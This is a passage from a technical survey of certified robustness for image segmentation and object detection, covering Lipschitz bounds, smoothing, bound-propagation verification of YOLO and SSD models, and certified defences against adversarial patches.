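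The Lipschitz bound is about 600 times faster, but this probably overstates its advantage. Doubling the runs from 60 to 120 added only 3 seconds, so most of the minute must be spent on something else, most likely computing a p-value for each pixel. That step could be much faster, because a p-value depends only on how many copies agree. With 120 copies there are only 121 possible counts, so the p-values could be computed once and reused. The 120 runs alone would take perhaps 6 seconds, still about 60 times as long as the Lipschitz bound.

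The accuracy columns also measure slightly different things. SegCertify's 84.8% consists of particular pixels, each with a guaranteed label, while the Lipschitz bound's 77.3% is a guaranteed count that doesn't identify which pixels are correct. Many of the pixels in that count could probably be changed individually by a very small perturbation. Raising the budget from 0.10 to 0.17 lowers the Lipschitz bound by 4.5 points, or about 47,000 pixels per image. For the attacker to be able to change that many, their typical radius must be only about 0.0006. The pixels with the next-smallest radii, which are still counted at 0.17, can't be much more robust, and none of them would be certified individually at that budget.

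SegCertify's higher accuracy could come from a tighter bound or a better base network. To separate the two, Massena and colleagues ran SegCertify and the Lipschitz bound on the same constrained network, using 128 by 128 pixel photographs of pets and a budget of 0.1. SegCertify needed more than 1,000 noisy copies of each image to beat the Lipschitz bound, which made it about 2,000 times slower. This suggests that much of smoothing's advantage on Cityscapes comes from using a more accurate, unconstrained network.

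### What a bound on missed pixels is worth

The guarantees are again much weaker for small objects than for the whole image. For the "person" class on Cityscapes, the guaranteed IoU falls from 47.4% with no attacker to 31.8% at a budget of 0.01, 11.4% at 0.05 and 3.8% at 0.1. At a budget of 0.1, the guarantee for the whole image still covers 81.8% of pixels. To compute the IoU bound, Massena and colleagues assume the attacker can relabel person pixels as something else or other pixels as persons, and they search over every way of splitting the budget between the two. The computation takes 8 milliseconds per image.

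They also tested the network on finding polyps in endoscopy images, where the main danger is missing one. The certified miss rate is the largest share of a polyp's pixels that an attacker could make the network miss.

| Budget | Certified miss rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61% |
| 0.2 | 77% |
| 0.3 | 87% |

At a budget of 0.1, the proof guarantees on average only that the network still finds 39% of the polyp's pixels. This budget would change each value by about a seventeenth of a grey level if spread evenly over a 256 by 256 colour image.

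The 61% is an upper limit, and a real attack may do far less damage. The bound is calculated as if an attacker could push the scores in any direction, although many such changes don't correspond to any change in the image. Attacks on 500 of the pet photographs confirmed that the networks were more robust than their certificates showed, and the difference grew with the budget. A low certified miss rate is therefore more informative than a high one. In one polyp image, the network missed 1% of the pixels without an attack and would provably miss no more than 14% at a budget of 0.25.

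A guarantee of 39% might be enough for an alarm that sounds when any part of an object is visible, but not for a system that measures the object's outline. Massena and colleagues also report the average budget needed to reach a given miss rate, which is 0.42 for a 70% miss rate. This average does not guarantee protection for any particular image, though it looks more reassuring than the table. If six of ten images needed a budget of 0.05 and four needed 0.98, the average would also be 0.42, and an attacker with a budget of 0.1 could succeed on six of the ten.

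On live video, the same calculation can use the network's own output in place of the true labels. For a connected group of pixels labelled "vehicle", it gives the budget needed to change 90% of them. If every pixel has a radius of 0.01, that budget is 0.19 for a vehicle of 20 by 20 pixels and 0.95 for one of 100 by 100. This is close to a certificate against disappearance and needs only a single run of the network, but it is weakest for small objects.

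### When the computed limit is wrong

Computing each certified radius involves dividing by $L$, so underestimating $L$ makes all the radii too large. Power iteration, the common way to estimate a matrix's largest singular value, approaches that value from below and can therefore underestimate it. Gram iteration avoids this problem by approaching the value from above.

Software errors can do much more damage. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) repeatedly halved the weights of one layer of an ordinary digit classifier and doubled those of the next. This barely changed the model's behaviour, but an earlier certifier computed a tiny Lipschitz constant for it. The certifier reported 98.4% of 10,000 test images as correct and robust at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of them.

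Even a correct $L$ applies to exact arithmetic, whereas deployed networks round their numbers. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found that rounding could invalidate certificates for normally trained classifiers, but only at radii around a millionth. Someone who controls the weights can make the effect much larger. Murray added large constants in one layer and cancelled them in the next, which magnified the rounding errors but barely changed accuracy. An ordinary search over images then disproved 7.9% of the certificates for one image classifier at a standard radius. Buyers should therefore not rely on a supplier's value of $L$.

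### Why detection has not followed

In July 2026, Lébé and colleagues applied the same constraints to SSD, an older one-stage detector. Their model, LipSSD, constrains the layers that extract features and the part that scores each candidate box's class, but leaves the part that predicts box coordinates, the score threshold and NMS unchanged. They claim only measured robustness, meaning that the detector did better under the attacks they tried.

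Their reasons for not producing a certificate include obstacles that any detector proof faces, such as NMS and the variable number of boxes. Another reason is that researchers don't know how well constrained networks can predict continuous values such as coordinates, which is why the box part has no constraint. Brau and colleagues point out that constrained networks have been proven to approximate any function with the same Lipschitz limit only when the function has a single output, and a box needs four.

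Lébé and colleagues also excluded transformers because they use attention, and found the internal modules of YOLO and of two-stage detectors harder to constrain. Orthogonal layers can't start from the pretrained weights that most detectors use, which may lower accuracy.

They tested two versions: LipSSD, which keeps the tighter limit, and SLipSSD, which rescales its layers to improve accuracy but has a higher Lipschitz constant as a result. The benchmarks were Pascal VOC (everyday photographs), KITTI (driving scenes) and LARD (runways seen from approaching aircraft in flight simulators, usually one very small object per image). The table gives AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and the last column is the lowest result under any of the attacks.

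| Benchmark and budget | Detector | No attack | Vanishing attack | Worst attack tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, 3.0 | SSD | 78.7% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| | SLipSSD | 65.1% | 19.5% | 7.0% |
| | LipSSD | 56.6% | 37.4% | 16.6% |
| KITTI, 1.0 | SSD | 79.8% | 32.7% | 20.9% |
| | SLipSSD | 80.0% | 76.3% | 53.8% |
| | LipSSD | 76.8% | 75.9% | 65.3% |
| LARD, 1.0 | SSD | 95.1% | 16.0% | 1.6% |
| | SLipSSD | 95.4% | 24.4% | 15.4% |
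| | LipSSD | 94.8% | 47.7% | 20.3% |

The gains on KITTI are large, with little loss of accuracy. On Pascal VOC, LipSSD loses 22 points with no attacker. LARD is the closest of the three to spotting a distant vehicle, and even LipSSD falls from 95% to 20% there under attack. That attack is faint, since a budget of 1.0 on a 1,024 by 1,024 image is about a seventh of a grey level per value. A constrained version of FCOS, another one-stage detector, did better on LARD, keeping 37% under the worst attack tried, but its AP with no attacker fell from 96.5% to 88.8%.

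Constraints also combine well with adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images. At a budget of 5.0 on Pascal VOC, adversarially trained SSD did slightly better than adversarially trained SLipSSD against the two attacks used in training, but SLipSSD did better against the other four, by 2 to 15 points.

The results also vary widely between attacks. On Pascal VOC, LipSSD kept 52% under an attack that changes labels and 17% under one aimed at the classification loss.

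The constrained part of LipSSD might still support a narrow certificate. Together, its layers can magnify an image change at most about 3 times, because one pooling layer can triple a change. If "truck" beat every other class, including "background", by 0.6 for some candidate box, "truck" would stay that candidate's top label for any image change below 0.6/(3 × 1.41) = 0.14. The certificate would cover only the label, because nothing would limit how far the box moved. Lébé and colleagues do not compute such a radius, though they consider constrained networks a promising route to certified detectors.

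## Verifying a detector by bounding its outputs

Verification tools compute guaranteed limits on a network's outputs over the whole perturbation set, without sampling. They analyse an ordinary network as it stands, whereas smoothing certifies a modified detector and Lipschitz certificates need a network built for the purpose. The computation and memory required grow very quickly with network and image size. Liu and colleagues estimate that even basic bound propagation could need more than 5,000 gigabytes of memory for a YOLO model with 640 by 640 pixel inputs. Most existing proofs therefore cover small networks, small images or very simple perturbations.

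### Bound propagation and exact search

Suppose a tiny network has one input $x$ that ranges from −1 to 1. Two neurons compute $\text{ReLU}(x + 0.5)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x)$, and the network's score is the first minus the second. The task is to prove that the score never exceeds 0.6.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) pushes ranges through the network one layer at a time:

1. Since $x$ lies between −1 and 1, $x + 0.5$ lies between −0.5 and 1.5.
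2. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the first neuron lies between 0 and 1.5 and the second between 0 and 1.
3. The score is at most 1.5 − 0 = 1.5.

The proof fails, although the true maximum is 0.5. IBP combined the largest value of the first neuron, which needs $x = 1$, with the smallest value of the second, which needs $x \le 0$. The ranges don't record that both neurons depend on the same $x$.

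Linear bound propagation keeps track of this by bounding each neuron above and below with linear functions of $x$. Over this range, the first neuron is at most $0.75x + 0.75$ and the second is at least $0.75x$. Subtracting the second bound from the first cancels $x$ and gives an upper bound of 0.75 on the difference, which is much better but still not enough. CROWN is the best-known method of this kind, and CROWN-IBP is a hybrid that reduces computation by using plain ranges for the hidden layers.

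Exact search splits the problem into cases. If $x$ is positive, both neurons pass their inputs on unchanged and the score is 0.5. If $x$ is negative, the second neuron is zero and the first is at most 0.5. The score therefore never exceeds 0.5, which completes the proof. Branch-and-bound tools automate this by computing bounds, splitting a neuron into its two cases wherever the bounds are too loose, and repeating until they have proved every piece or found an input that breaks the property.

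Researchers call such a method complete because, with unlimited time, it always reaches one answer or the other. The search can be slow, since 30 neurons that could each be active or inactive create about a billion cases. Good bounds settle most of those cases early, so better bounds usually make the search faster.

### Box decoding, overlap and suppression

For a classifier, a verifier only has to compare scores at the end. A detector adds three calculations after its last layer, and each can make a tight bound loose.

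Anchor-based detectors, such as SSD and the older YOLO models, output offsets from preset boxes called anchors. In YOLOv2, the width of a box is the anchor's width multiplied by $e^{o}$, where $o$ is the width offset the network outputs. If the anchor is 40 pixels wide, an offset between −0.1 and 0.1 gives a box between about 36 and 44 pixels wide.

Converting bounds on the centre, width and height into separate bounds on each edge loses information. Suppose a truck's box is 40 by 40 pixels, its centre can move by up to 5 pixels horizontally and vertically, and its width and height can each be anything from 36 to 44. Each edge can then move by up to 7 pixels. A verifier that treats the edges as independent has to allow for a 26 by 26 box, whose IoU with the original is 0.42. But the width and height can't fall below 36, and the real worst case is a 36 by 36 box shifted diagonally, with an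 IoU of 0.60. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the same network bounds give a certificate only if the verifier accounts for the limits on width and height.

IoU causes a similar problem because the predicted box appears in both the overlap and the union. Take a 100 by 100 pixel truck and a predicted box that matches it, but whose sides can each move by up to 10 pixels in either direction. The overlap is at least 6,400 square pixels, and the predicted box's area is at most 14,400. Interval arithmetic gives a union of at most 10,000 + 14,400 − 6,400 = 18,000, so the lower bound on the IoU is about 0.36. This bound is loose because it assumes that the box is at its smallest and its largest at the same time. Checking the 16 corner boxes gives the exact worst case, 0.64.

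NMS is even harder, because whether it keeps a box depends on how that box's score and position compare with those of every other candidate. The simplest way to avoid this problem is to verify a network that outputs only one box.

### A runway detector with one box

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to aircraft landing in *Verification for Object Detection*. (The first author is not the Cohen of the smoothing theorem.) Their runway-detection network has three convolutional and three linear layers, takes a 256 by 256 colour image and outputs four box coordinates. They tested it on 40 synthetic images of approaches to Reykjavík's domestic airport in clear weather.

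The method has two steps:

1. Bound propagation gives a guaranteed range for each corner coordinate.
2. A second calculation turns those ranges into a lower bound on the IoU with the true box, using either ordinary interval arithmetic or the exact minimum. The box has a certificate if the bound is at least 0.5.

The results below use CROWN for the first step. Noise can change each pixel value separately, while a brightness change adds the same amount to all of them.

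| Permitted change | In grey levels | Certified, ordinary interval IoU | Certified, exact IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, 0.0004 | 0.10 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| Noise, 0.0006 | 0.15 | 2.8% | 75.0% |
| Noise, 0.0008 | 0.20 | 0.0% | 27.8% |
| Brightness, 0.004 | 1.0 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Brightness, 0.006 | 1.5 | 38.9% | 86.1% |
| Brightness, 0.008 | 2.0 | 11.1% | 66.7% |

Both steps need tight bounds. Using CROWN-IBP for the first step with exact IoU certified only 8.3% of boxes at the smallest noise level, and plain IBP never certified a box. The exact IoU calculation takes longer than the ordinary one, but this time is negligible compared with the time needed to bound the network.

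The percentages fit a total of 36 boxes, not 40, so the noise results correspond to 35, 27 and 10 certified boxes. With only 36 boxes, the true rate behind the 27.8% could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 45%.

Cohen and colleagues do not state the pixel scale, but their results make it fairly clear that it runs from 0 to 1. They certified 82.5% of boxes against a contrast setting of 0.01, which presumably means a 1% change, and 66.7% against a brightness change of 0.008. On a scale from 0 to 1, a 1% contrast change alters a bright pixel by up to 0.01, which is close to the brightness change, so the two results are consistent. On a scale from 0 to 255, it would alter a bright pixel by up to 2.55, and the brightness change would be harder to certify despite being about 300 times smaller. The grey levels in the table are therefore based on a scale from 0 to 1.

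On that scale, the noise is very faint. Stored images use whole grey levels, so no other stored image lies within 0.2 levels of the original. The certificate covers real changes only because the network's input is shrunk from a larger picture, and averaging can turn whole-level changes in some of the original pixels into fractions of a level.

Noise of up to 0.0008 per value on an image of this size has an l2 norm of at most 0.35, so it falls within the 0.36 budget that Chiang and colleagues used for median smoothing. That budget also allows an attacker to concentrate the change in a few pixels. The proof here covers a much smaller set of perturbations, but it applies to the network itself and has no sampling error.

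In a sequence of images from one approach, a brightness change of half a grey level had little effect near the runway, but the worst-case IoU fell to 0.34 in an image taken further away. Cohen and colleagues call the network a toy model and attribute the instability to the aircraft being too far from the runway.

### Combining two stages of a landing system

Some landing systems pass the detector's box to a second network, which finds the corners of the runway in a crop of the image around the box. Cohen and colleagues combine their results with another group's verification of a corner-finding network. Their detector tolerates noise of 0.0002 in every test case, and the second network tolerates $10^{-8}$. They take the smaller number as the tolerance of the whole system, and call this combination naive.

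This rule is unsound in general. The second network's certificate covers small changes to the pixels of one particular crop, but a change to the image can also move the box, which changes the crop. A one-pixel shift across the edge of a runway can replace a dark pixel with one 100 grey levels brighter, a change about 39 million times larger than $10^{-8}$.

The detector's certificate only guarantees an IoU of 0.5, so the crop can still cut off part of the runway. A box that covers exactly the left half of the runway's true box meets that standard, but it leaves the right-hand corners out of the crop. The second network then cannot find them, however robust it is to noise.

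Taking the smaller tolerance is sound if the detector's bounds are so tight that, after rounding to whole pixels, every permitted change gives the same crop. Otherwise, the second network needs a certificate for every crop the detector could produce. If each side of the box can land on three pixel positions, there are 81 crops, and with five positions there are 625. Certifying them all is feasible for a small network, but it requires the detector's coordinate ranges, which a guarantee of IoU at least 0.5 alone doesn't provide.

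The table's combined percentages may overstate how many cases pass both stages. At a brightness change of 0.006, each stage passes at least 80% of its test cases, and the combined figure is also 80%. If the two stages fail on different images, as few as 60% might pass both. The noise tolerance of $10^{-8}$ has little practical value because 32-bit arithmetic rounds away a change that small for any pixel above a quarter of full brightness.

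### Complete search on small detectors

The runway method can prove that a box is stable but not that it is unstable. *Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection* (Elboher, Raviv and colleagues, 2024) uses a complete search to do both. It is an earlier version of the paper that lists four detection failures.

They add layers to the end of the network that compute the overlap and the union. To avoid dividing one by the other, the last layer computes

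$$\text{overlap} - \tau \times \text{union}$$

which is positive exactly when the IoU exceeds the threshold $\tau$. They pass the extended network to α,β-CROWN, a leading verification tool, which first tries to attack it, then tries quick bounds, and finally runs branch-and-bound. To cover wrong labels as well, they run a separate check that the class stays the same.

Their networks follow the design of the runway detector, with two or three convolutional layers, two or three linear layers and a single output box. The runway model has 16.9 million parameters, almost all in its linear layers. The digit model has 2.0 million parameters and finds one handwritten digit on a 90 by 90 black background. The table compares the complete search with the best interval method, which pairs CROWN-IBP with exact IoU. Each query covers one image at one noise level and has a five-minute limit.

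| Test | Method | Proved robust | Found an attack | Undecided | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Interval bounds | 240 | 0 | 440 | 0.01 s |
| Digits | Complete search | 183 | 240 | 257 | 2.7 s |
| Runways | Interval bounds | 263 | 0 | 457 | 0.01 s |
| Runways | Complete search | 135 | 259 | 286 | 1.6 s |

Elboher and colleagues stress that their method solves about 70% more queries. The gain comes entirely from the attacks it finds, because it proves fewer boxes robust than the interval method. One likely reason it proves fewer is that the overlap is a product of two unknown lengths, which linear bounds approximate loosely, while the exact interval calculation loses no precision at that step. In theory, further splitting would close the gap, but the time limit ends the search first.

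The two methods therefore work best together. A provably robust box cannot be successfully attacked, so the interval proofs and the attacks resolve different queries. On the digits, they resolve 480 of the 680 queries in total, compared with 423 for the complete search alone.

The runway figures need more caution. The paper's text gives 434 solved queries, but the table's entries add up to 394. The interval rows total 720 queries and the complete-search rows 680, so the two methods didn't run on the same set. The average times probably leave out queries that reached the limit, because if 257 of 680 queries had each used five minutes, the average would exceed 100 seconds.

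Fewer boxes can be proved robust at a stricter IoU threshold. In a third test, on 64 by 64 images of traffic signs, Elboher and colleagues proved all 100 boxes robust to noise of 0.0001 at a threshold of 0.5, but only 84 at 0.6 and 55 at 0.7. Much of this drop probably reflects the network's accuracy more than its robustness. Its average IoU with no attacker is 0.73, so many of its boxes start close to 0.7 or below it.

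### Single objects in SSD and YOLO

The first proofs for recognisable detector designs came in March 2026, from Brückner, Mercado and colleagues (2026), in *IoUCert*. Their method handles anchors, several prediction grids and confidence scores, as long as the image contains only one object. It works as follows:

1. Bound propagation gives a range for every offset and every score.
2. The method finds the highest score that some box is guaranteed to reach, and discards every box that cannot match it. If one box scores between 0.5 and 0.9 and another between 0.7 and 0.8, either could come top, so both stay. A box that can't exceed 0.6 goes.
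3. For each remaining box, it computes the exact range of IoU from the ranges of the centre, width and height. This avoids the loss from treating the edges as independent, and takes 169 candidate points per box.
4. If every remaining box has the right class, a high enough score and a high enough IoU, the image has a certificate. If every one fails, the detector is not robust. Otherwise the tool splits a neuron and starts again.

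Step 3 works because each decoding formula is monotonic in its offset, so the endpoints of an offset's range give the exact endpoints of the range for the centre or width.

Ordinary NMS always keeps the top-scoring box, so a proof that this box stays on the object also shows that the object won't disappear from the detector's output. The proof doesn't rule out extra boxes elsewhere, and in an image with two trucks it would cover at most one of them.

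Brückner and colleagues tested each model on 50 images that it got right when they were unaltered. The SSD and YOLOv3 models detect runways, while the YOLOv2 model, which comes from a verification competition, detects everyday objects. The table shows how many images are certified against any brightness change up to the stated size, and the average time per image on a current high-end graphics card.

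| Detector | Parameters | Input | Brightness 0.1 | Time | Brightness 0.3 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 11.3 million | 128 × 128 | 40 | 731 s | 9 | 458 s |
| YOLOv2, reduced | – | 52 × 52 | 47 | 24 s | 28 | 39 s |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 8.7 million | 64 × 64 | 50 | 20 s | 50 | 56 s |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 8.7 million | 128 × 128 | 50 | 191 s | 42 | 381 s |

The tool settled all of these cases, so each image without a certificate has a known brightness change that makes the detector fail. The tool also finds failures caused by changes that look harmless to a person. In one runway image, a barely visible change cut the IoU from 0.89 to 0.11.

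These budgets are much larger than the noise of 0.0008. On a scale from 0 to 1, a brightness change of 0.1 is about 25 grey levels, and on a 128 by 128 colour image its l2 size is 22, about 60 times the budget in the median smoothing experiments. But a brightness change is a single number applied to every pixel, so the verifier only has to search a line, while per-pixel noise on the same image has 49,152 independent values. The certificate is useful for changes in exposure, but it does not cover an attacker who alters pixels individually, even by much smaller amounts.

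The tests also covered two similarly simple changes, contrast and motion blur. The larger YOLOv3 model was certified on 49 of 50 images under the strongest horizontal blur, at 433 seconds per image. The smaller model was certified on 49 images for a contrast change of 0.8 but on none for 1.0, presumably because a change of 1.0 can remove all contrast, leaving a blank image.

Such a proof may require retraining the detector first. YOLO models usually shrink their internal feature maps by keeping the largest value in each small block (max pooling). Max pooling is hard to bound, so Brückner and colleagues used the average instead. For the 64 by 64 model, this barely changed AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 (86.6% with averages, 86.9% with maxima). At a brightness change of 0.3, however, the tool certified all 50 images for the averaging model in 56 seconds each. For the max-pooling model, it certified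 15 and timed out on 33, with a limit of 30 minutes per image.

The tighter IoU bounds had little effect on total speed. They were more than 50% tighter than the corner-based bounds from the 2024 runway work, but on SSD at a brightness change of 0.1, the search took 731 seconds instead of 739, and the number of branches fell from 2,103 to 2,027. Each tighter calculation takes more computation, and most of the computation goes into propagating bounds through the network.

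The 64 by 64 images also make the method look slightly better than it is, because Brückner and colleagues cropped them so that every runway was at least 10 pixels across. A distant vehicle in an uncropped frame could easily be smaller.

### The competition's YOLO benchmark

The reduced YOLOv2 model in the table comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which research groups run their verification tools on shared problems. It keeps YOLOv2's anchor-based output but replaces the large feature extractor with a much smaller one. Its 52 by 52 input has about 150 times fewer pixels than a 640 by 640 image, so a vehicle 20 pixels wide in the larger image would be less than 2 pixels wide in the input.

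A tool proves the competition's property if it shows that, under every permitted change, at least one box survives. This can be easier than proving that one particular box always survives. Suppose two candidate boxes on the same truck can each fall below the score threshold, but never under the same change. At least one box then always remains, although neither survives every change. A tool cannot prove this from a separate range for each score, because the ranges don't show which scores occur together, so it has to analyze both boxes jointly.

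Brückner and colleagues point out that the competition's queries cover only specific anchor boxes and class predictions, not the whole detection pipeline. A box can keep a high enough score and still be in the wrong place, or NMS can delete it in favour of a worse box with a higher score. A good result on this benchmark is therefore evidence of a tool's speed on YOLO-like networks, but only weak evidence that it could certify a working detector.

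### Checking a full YOLO pipeline by sampling

Liu and colleagues' method, published at ICLR 2026, takes one real object at a time and tries to show that random noise will rarely make the detector miss it. The method includes NMS and works on unmodified YOLO models with 640 by 640 inputs and many objects per image. To reach that size, it replaces guaranteed output ranges with ranges estimated by sampling.

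One method estimates the range of each output by sampling. It runs the detector on 30,000 random input changes within the budget and records the largest deviation of each output from its clean value. It then runs the detector on 5,000 fresh random changes and finds the smallest factor by which all these limits must be multiplied to cover every output in every run. As in the conformal reachability method for segmentation, only this factor needs a guarantee, so the sample size doesn't depend on the number of outputs. Guaranteeing a separate limit for each output would take about a billion samples.

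The paper claims with 99% confidence that the stretched ranges cover at least 99% of random changes, but its 5,000 samples support a stronger claim. If one random change in 1,000 fell outside the ranges, all 5,000 samples would fall inside them only 0.7% of the time.

**The NMS check.** An optimisation program then looks for one candidate box that is safe everywhere within the ranges. Two conditions must hold:

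- The box always has the right class, a score above 0.25 and a high enough IoU with the real object.
- No badly placed box of the same class can overlap it by 0.45 or more while matching or beating its score.

Suppose box A on a truck always scores between 0.70 and 0.90 and stays well placed. Box B overlaps A, but might have an IoU of only 0.4 with the truck. If B's score can reach 0.80, B could outrank A and cause NMS to delete it, so A is not safe. If B's score never exceeds 0.65, A is safe from B. Deleting A is harmless if the box that outranks it is also well placed, because the truck still has a good detection. If at least one box is safe, NMS keeps a good detection of the truck for any output within the ranges. This step is a proof, and it takes 4.9 seconds per object on average.

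The check can fail because the ranges include combinations of outputs that the network never produces. In the example, A's lowest score might never occur together with B's highest. When the check fails, the solver returns one offending combination. Liu and colleagues use sampling to estimate its distance from the nearest output the network produces, cut a ball of that radius around it out of the permitted region, and run the check again. One round raised the average lower bound on IoU by 0.08 to 0.17, depending on the model and budget. Each extra round weakens both the coverage and the confidence by about a percentage point, so they stop after one.

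The method guarantees, with 98% confidence, that an object survives at least 98% of random changes. Certifying each object takes 37,000 runs of the detector. Liu and colleagues tested eight YOLO models on 100 COCO images with 527 objects, using uniform noise of up to one or two grey levels per value. To check the certificates, they tested each object on a million new random changes. For YOLO11x at one grey level, 390 objects survived all million changes. The method certified about 370 of these, plus about 4 that failed at least once, which the 98% guarantee allows. In total, it certified 71% of objects at one grey level and 62% at two.

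These rates are far higher than any from median smoothing on COCO, but the guarantee is modest. If the noise is independent in each frame, a detector that loses the object 2% of the time will lose it about once every 1.7 seconds at 30 frames a second. The 98% confidence also applies to each object separately, so about 7 of the 374 certificates could be wrong.

The same approach can rule out invented objects if the NMS check instead requires that any box that might appear in the output overlaps a real object. Liu and colleagues tried this on only 10 images, with three kinds of noise, and every detection it certified passed the million-sample check.

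### What an attacker can still do

Like the other guarantees over random changes, this one does not cover an attacker who searches for the rare failures. For noise of one grey level on a 640 by 640 image, a deliberate change can move the image about 2,000 times further towards a missed detection than a typical random change.

The paper's own comparison suggests that attackers can find such failures in practice. Liu and colleagues ran a 20-step gradient attack within the same budget and compared the lowest IoU it reached with their certified lower bound, which would never be the higher of the two if it held against attackers. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the average difference was between 0.42 and 0.53, depending on the model.

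These bounds are almost certainly above the attack's result for most objects. The paper also reports a cruder bound, based only on a million random samples, which should generally be higher because it ignores outputs the samples missed. The cruder bound is even further from the attack's result, which makes sense only if that result is below both bounds. A smaller gap does mean a better bound, as the paper says, but the gap also measures how far an attacker can push a box below its certified IoU.

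Brückner and colleagues call these certificates unsound for this reason. Liu and colleagues say that they target sensor noise, not worst-case attacks, and that their guarantee depends on the assumed distribution. They argue that requiring robustness to every change often makes a network perform much worse.

If a detector may be attacked, one precaution that takes little compute is to run a gradient attack on every certified object and withdraw the certificate wherever the attack succeeds. A stronger attack might still succeed on the remaining objects.

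## Certifying against patches

Most certificates so far assume a limit on how much an attacker can change the image's pixels. A patch attack has no such limit inside its own region. A 64 by 64 pixel sticker covers only 1% of a 640 by 640 image, but it can change the image by up to 111 in l2 norm, about 300 times the 0.36 budget in the median smoothing experiments. Smoothing against a change that large would need noise strong enough to erase the picture. Patch certificates instead rely on the other 99% of the pixels, which the attacker can't change.

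A patch can affect detections elsewhere in the image because a modern detector's output at each position depends on a large part of the image. Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, cite earlier attacks in which a printed patch hid objects far from it, and others in which a printed T-shirt hid its wearer. They therefore certify separately against patches far from an object, close to it and over it.

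### Raising an alert when an object goes missing

DetectorGuard was the first certified defence for detectors against patches that hide objects. It runs an ordinary detector alongside a second network that can only see small pieces of the image at a time:

1. The detector returns its boxes as usual.
2. The second network, BagNet, computes a 48 by 48 grid of features, each of which depends on only 33 by 33 pixels. It uses them to classify small windows of the image as some kind of object or as background.
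3. DetectorGuard marks every location where the evidence for an object is strong, ignoring which class it is.
4. It clears the marks inside each of the detector's boxes, because the box explains them.
5. If a dense cluster of marks remains, it discards all the boxes and raises an alert. Otherwise it returns the detector's boxes unchanged.

The proof relies on a patch affecting only a few features. In a 416 by 416 pixel image, a 32 by 32 pixel patch affects at most 8 by 8 of the 48 by 48 features. DetectorGuard also replaces negative evidence with zero, so an attacker trying to hide an object can at most erase the evidence from those features. To certify a truck, the procedure erases the features a patch would affect at every possible position and checks that a cluster of marks always remains on the truck. A 100 by 100 pixel truck spans roughly 12 by 12 features, so a patch in its middle leaves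 more than half of them. A 40 by 40 pixel truck spans only about 5 by 5 features, and the patch can erase them all.

The certificate guarantees that DetectorGuard will either report a box on part of the truck or raise an alert. This is weaker than a recovery certificate, which guarantees that the output stays correct under attack. Researchers call the weaker guarantee "certified detection", where "detection" means noticing the attack, so a "certified detection" method may not involve object detectors.

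An alert is useful only if someone can act on it. Xiang and Mittal suggest that a self-driving car could hand control back to the driver. But a drone following a target has nobody to alert once jamming has cut its link.

DetectorGuard lowers AP by less than one percentage point when there is no attack, since it normally returns the detector's own boxes. With YOLOv4, it raised false alerts on 4.0% of clean images from Pascal VOC and 1.7% of those from KITTI. At 30 frames a second, the KITTI rate averages one false alert every two seconds. With a 32 by 32 patch, it certified 25% of VOC objects against far patches, 19% against close ones and 8% against patches over the object.

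### Looking at one side of a line

ObjectSeeker, from Xiang and colleagues, provides a recovery certificate. It needs no second network and works with any detector:

1. Draw 30 evenly spaced vertical lines and 30 horizontal lines across the image.
2. For each line, blank out everything on one side and run the detector on the rest. Then do the same for the other side. This takes 120 runs.
3. Run the detector once on the full image to get the base boxes.
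4. Delete each box from step 2 if more than 60% of its area lies inside a base box of the same class. Most of these boxes are duplicates.
5. Group the remaining boxes that almost contain one another, and replace each group with the smallest box that covers it.
6. Return these boxes together with the base boxes.

Suppose a 640-pixel-wide image has a truck in columns 400 to 499 and a 64-pixel-wide patch in columns 200 to 263. Seven of the vertical lines fall between the patch and the truck. Blanking everything to the left of any of these lines removes the whole patch and leaves the whole truck. The detector's input in that run, and therefore its output, is the same whatever the attacker prints. The lines don't depend on the patch's size or shape, so ObjectSeeker can be run without knowing either in advance.

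Now suppose the patch is on the truck, covering pixels 420 to 483 horizontally and at the same position within the truck's height. The nearest line to the right of the patch is at 504, past the end of the truck. The only views of the truck without the patch are strips 20 pixels wide, and the detector must recognise the truck from one of them.

A good box from a patch-free run must also survive steps 4 and 5, even though the attacker may control the base boxes. If a base box deletes it, that base box must overlap the truck. Let $b_t$ be the true box and $b_m$ the box from the patch-free run, with $|\cdot|$ for area. The share of the truck that the deleting box covers is then more than

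$$\frac{0.6\,|b_m| - |b_m \setminus b_t|}{|b_t|}$$

where $b_m \setminus b_t$ is the part of $b_m$ that lies outside the truck. For a truck of 10,000 pixels and a box of 9,000, of which 1,000 lie outside the truck, the formula gives (5,400 − 1,000)/10,000 = 44%. Step 5 can only enlarge a box, so it can't reduce this share. The truck has a certificate if, for every possible patch position, some patch-free run gives a box for which the formula is positive. This means that more than 40% of the box must lie on the truck. The proof involves no sampling, so the certificate has no failure probability.

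Xiang and colleagues tested both methods on YOLOR, a one-stage detector, with a square patch covering 1% of the image. They set the score threshold so that, with no attacker, the detector found 80% of objects on VOC and KITTI and 60% on COCO. The last three columns give certified recall.

| Benchmark | Method | AP, no attack | Far patch | Close patch | Patch over object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
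| VOC | Undefended | 94.3% | – | – | – |
| | DetectorGuard | 93.0% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| | ObjectSeeker | 92.9% | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| COCO | Undefended | 70.3% | – | – | – |
| | DetectorGuard | 69.6% | 13.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| | ObjectSeeker | 69.3% | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
| KITTI | Undefended | 93.2% | – | – | – |
| | DetectorGuard | 93.0% | 24.2% | 8.3% | 0.7% |
| | ObjectSeeker | 92.9% | 82.3% | 48.9% | 10.3% |

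ObjectSeeker lowers AP by about one point when there is no attack. The paper reports certified recall roughly 10 to 40 points higher than DetectorGuard's on VOC and COCO. That comparison ignores class labels because DetectorGuard can't certify them. Requiring the correct label, as the table does, lowers ObjectSeeker's certified recall by about three points.

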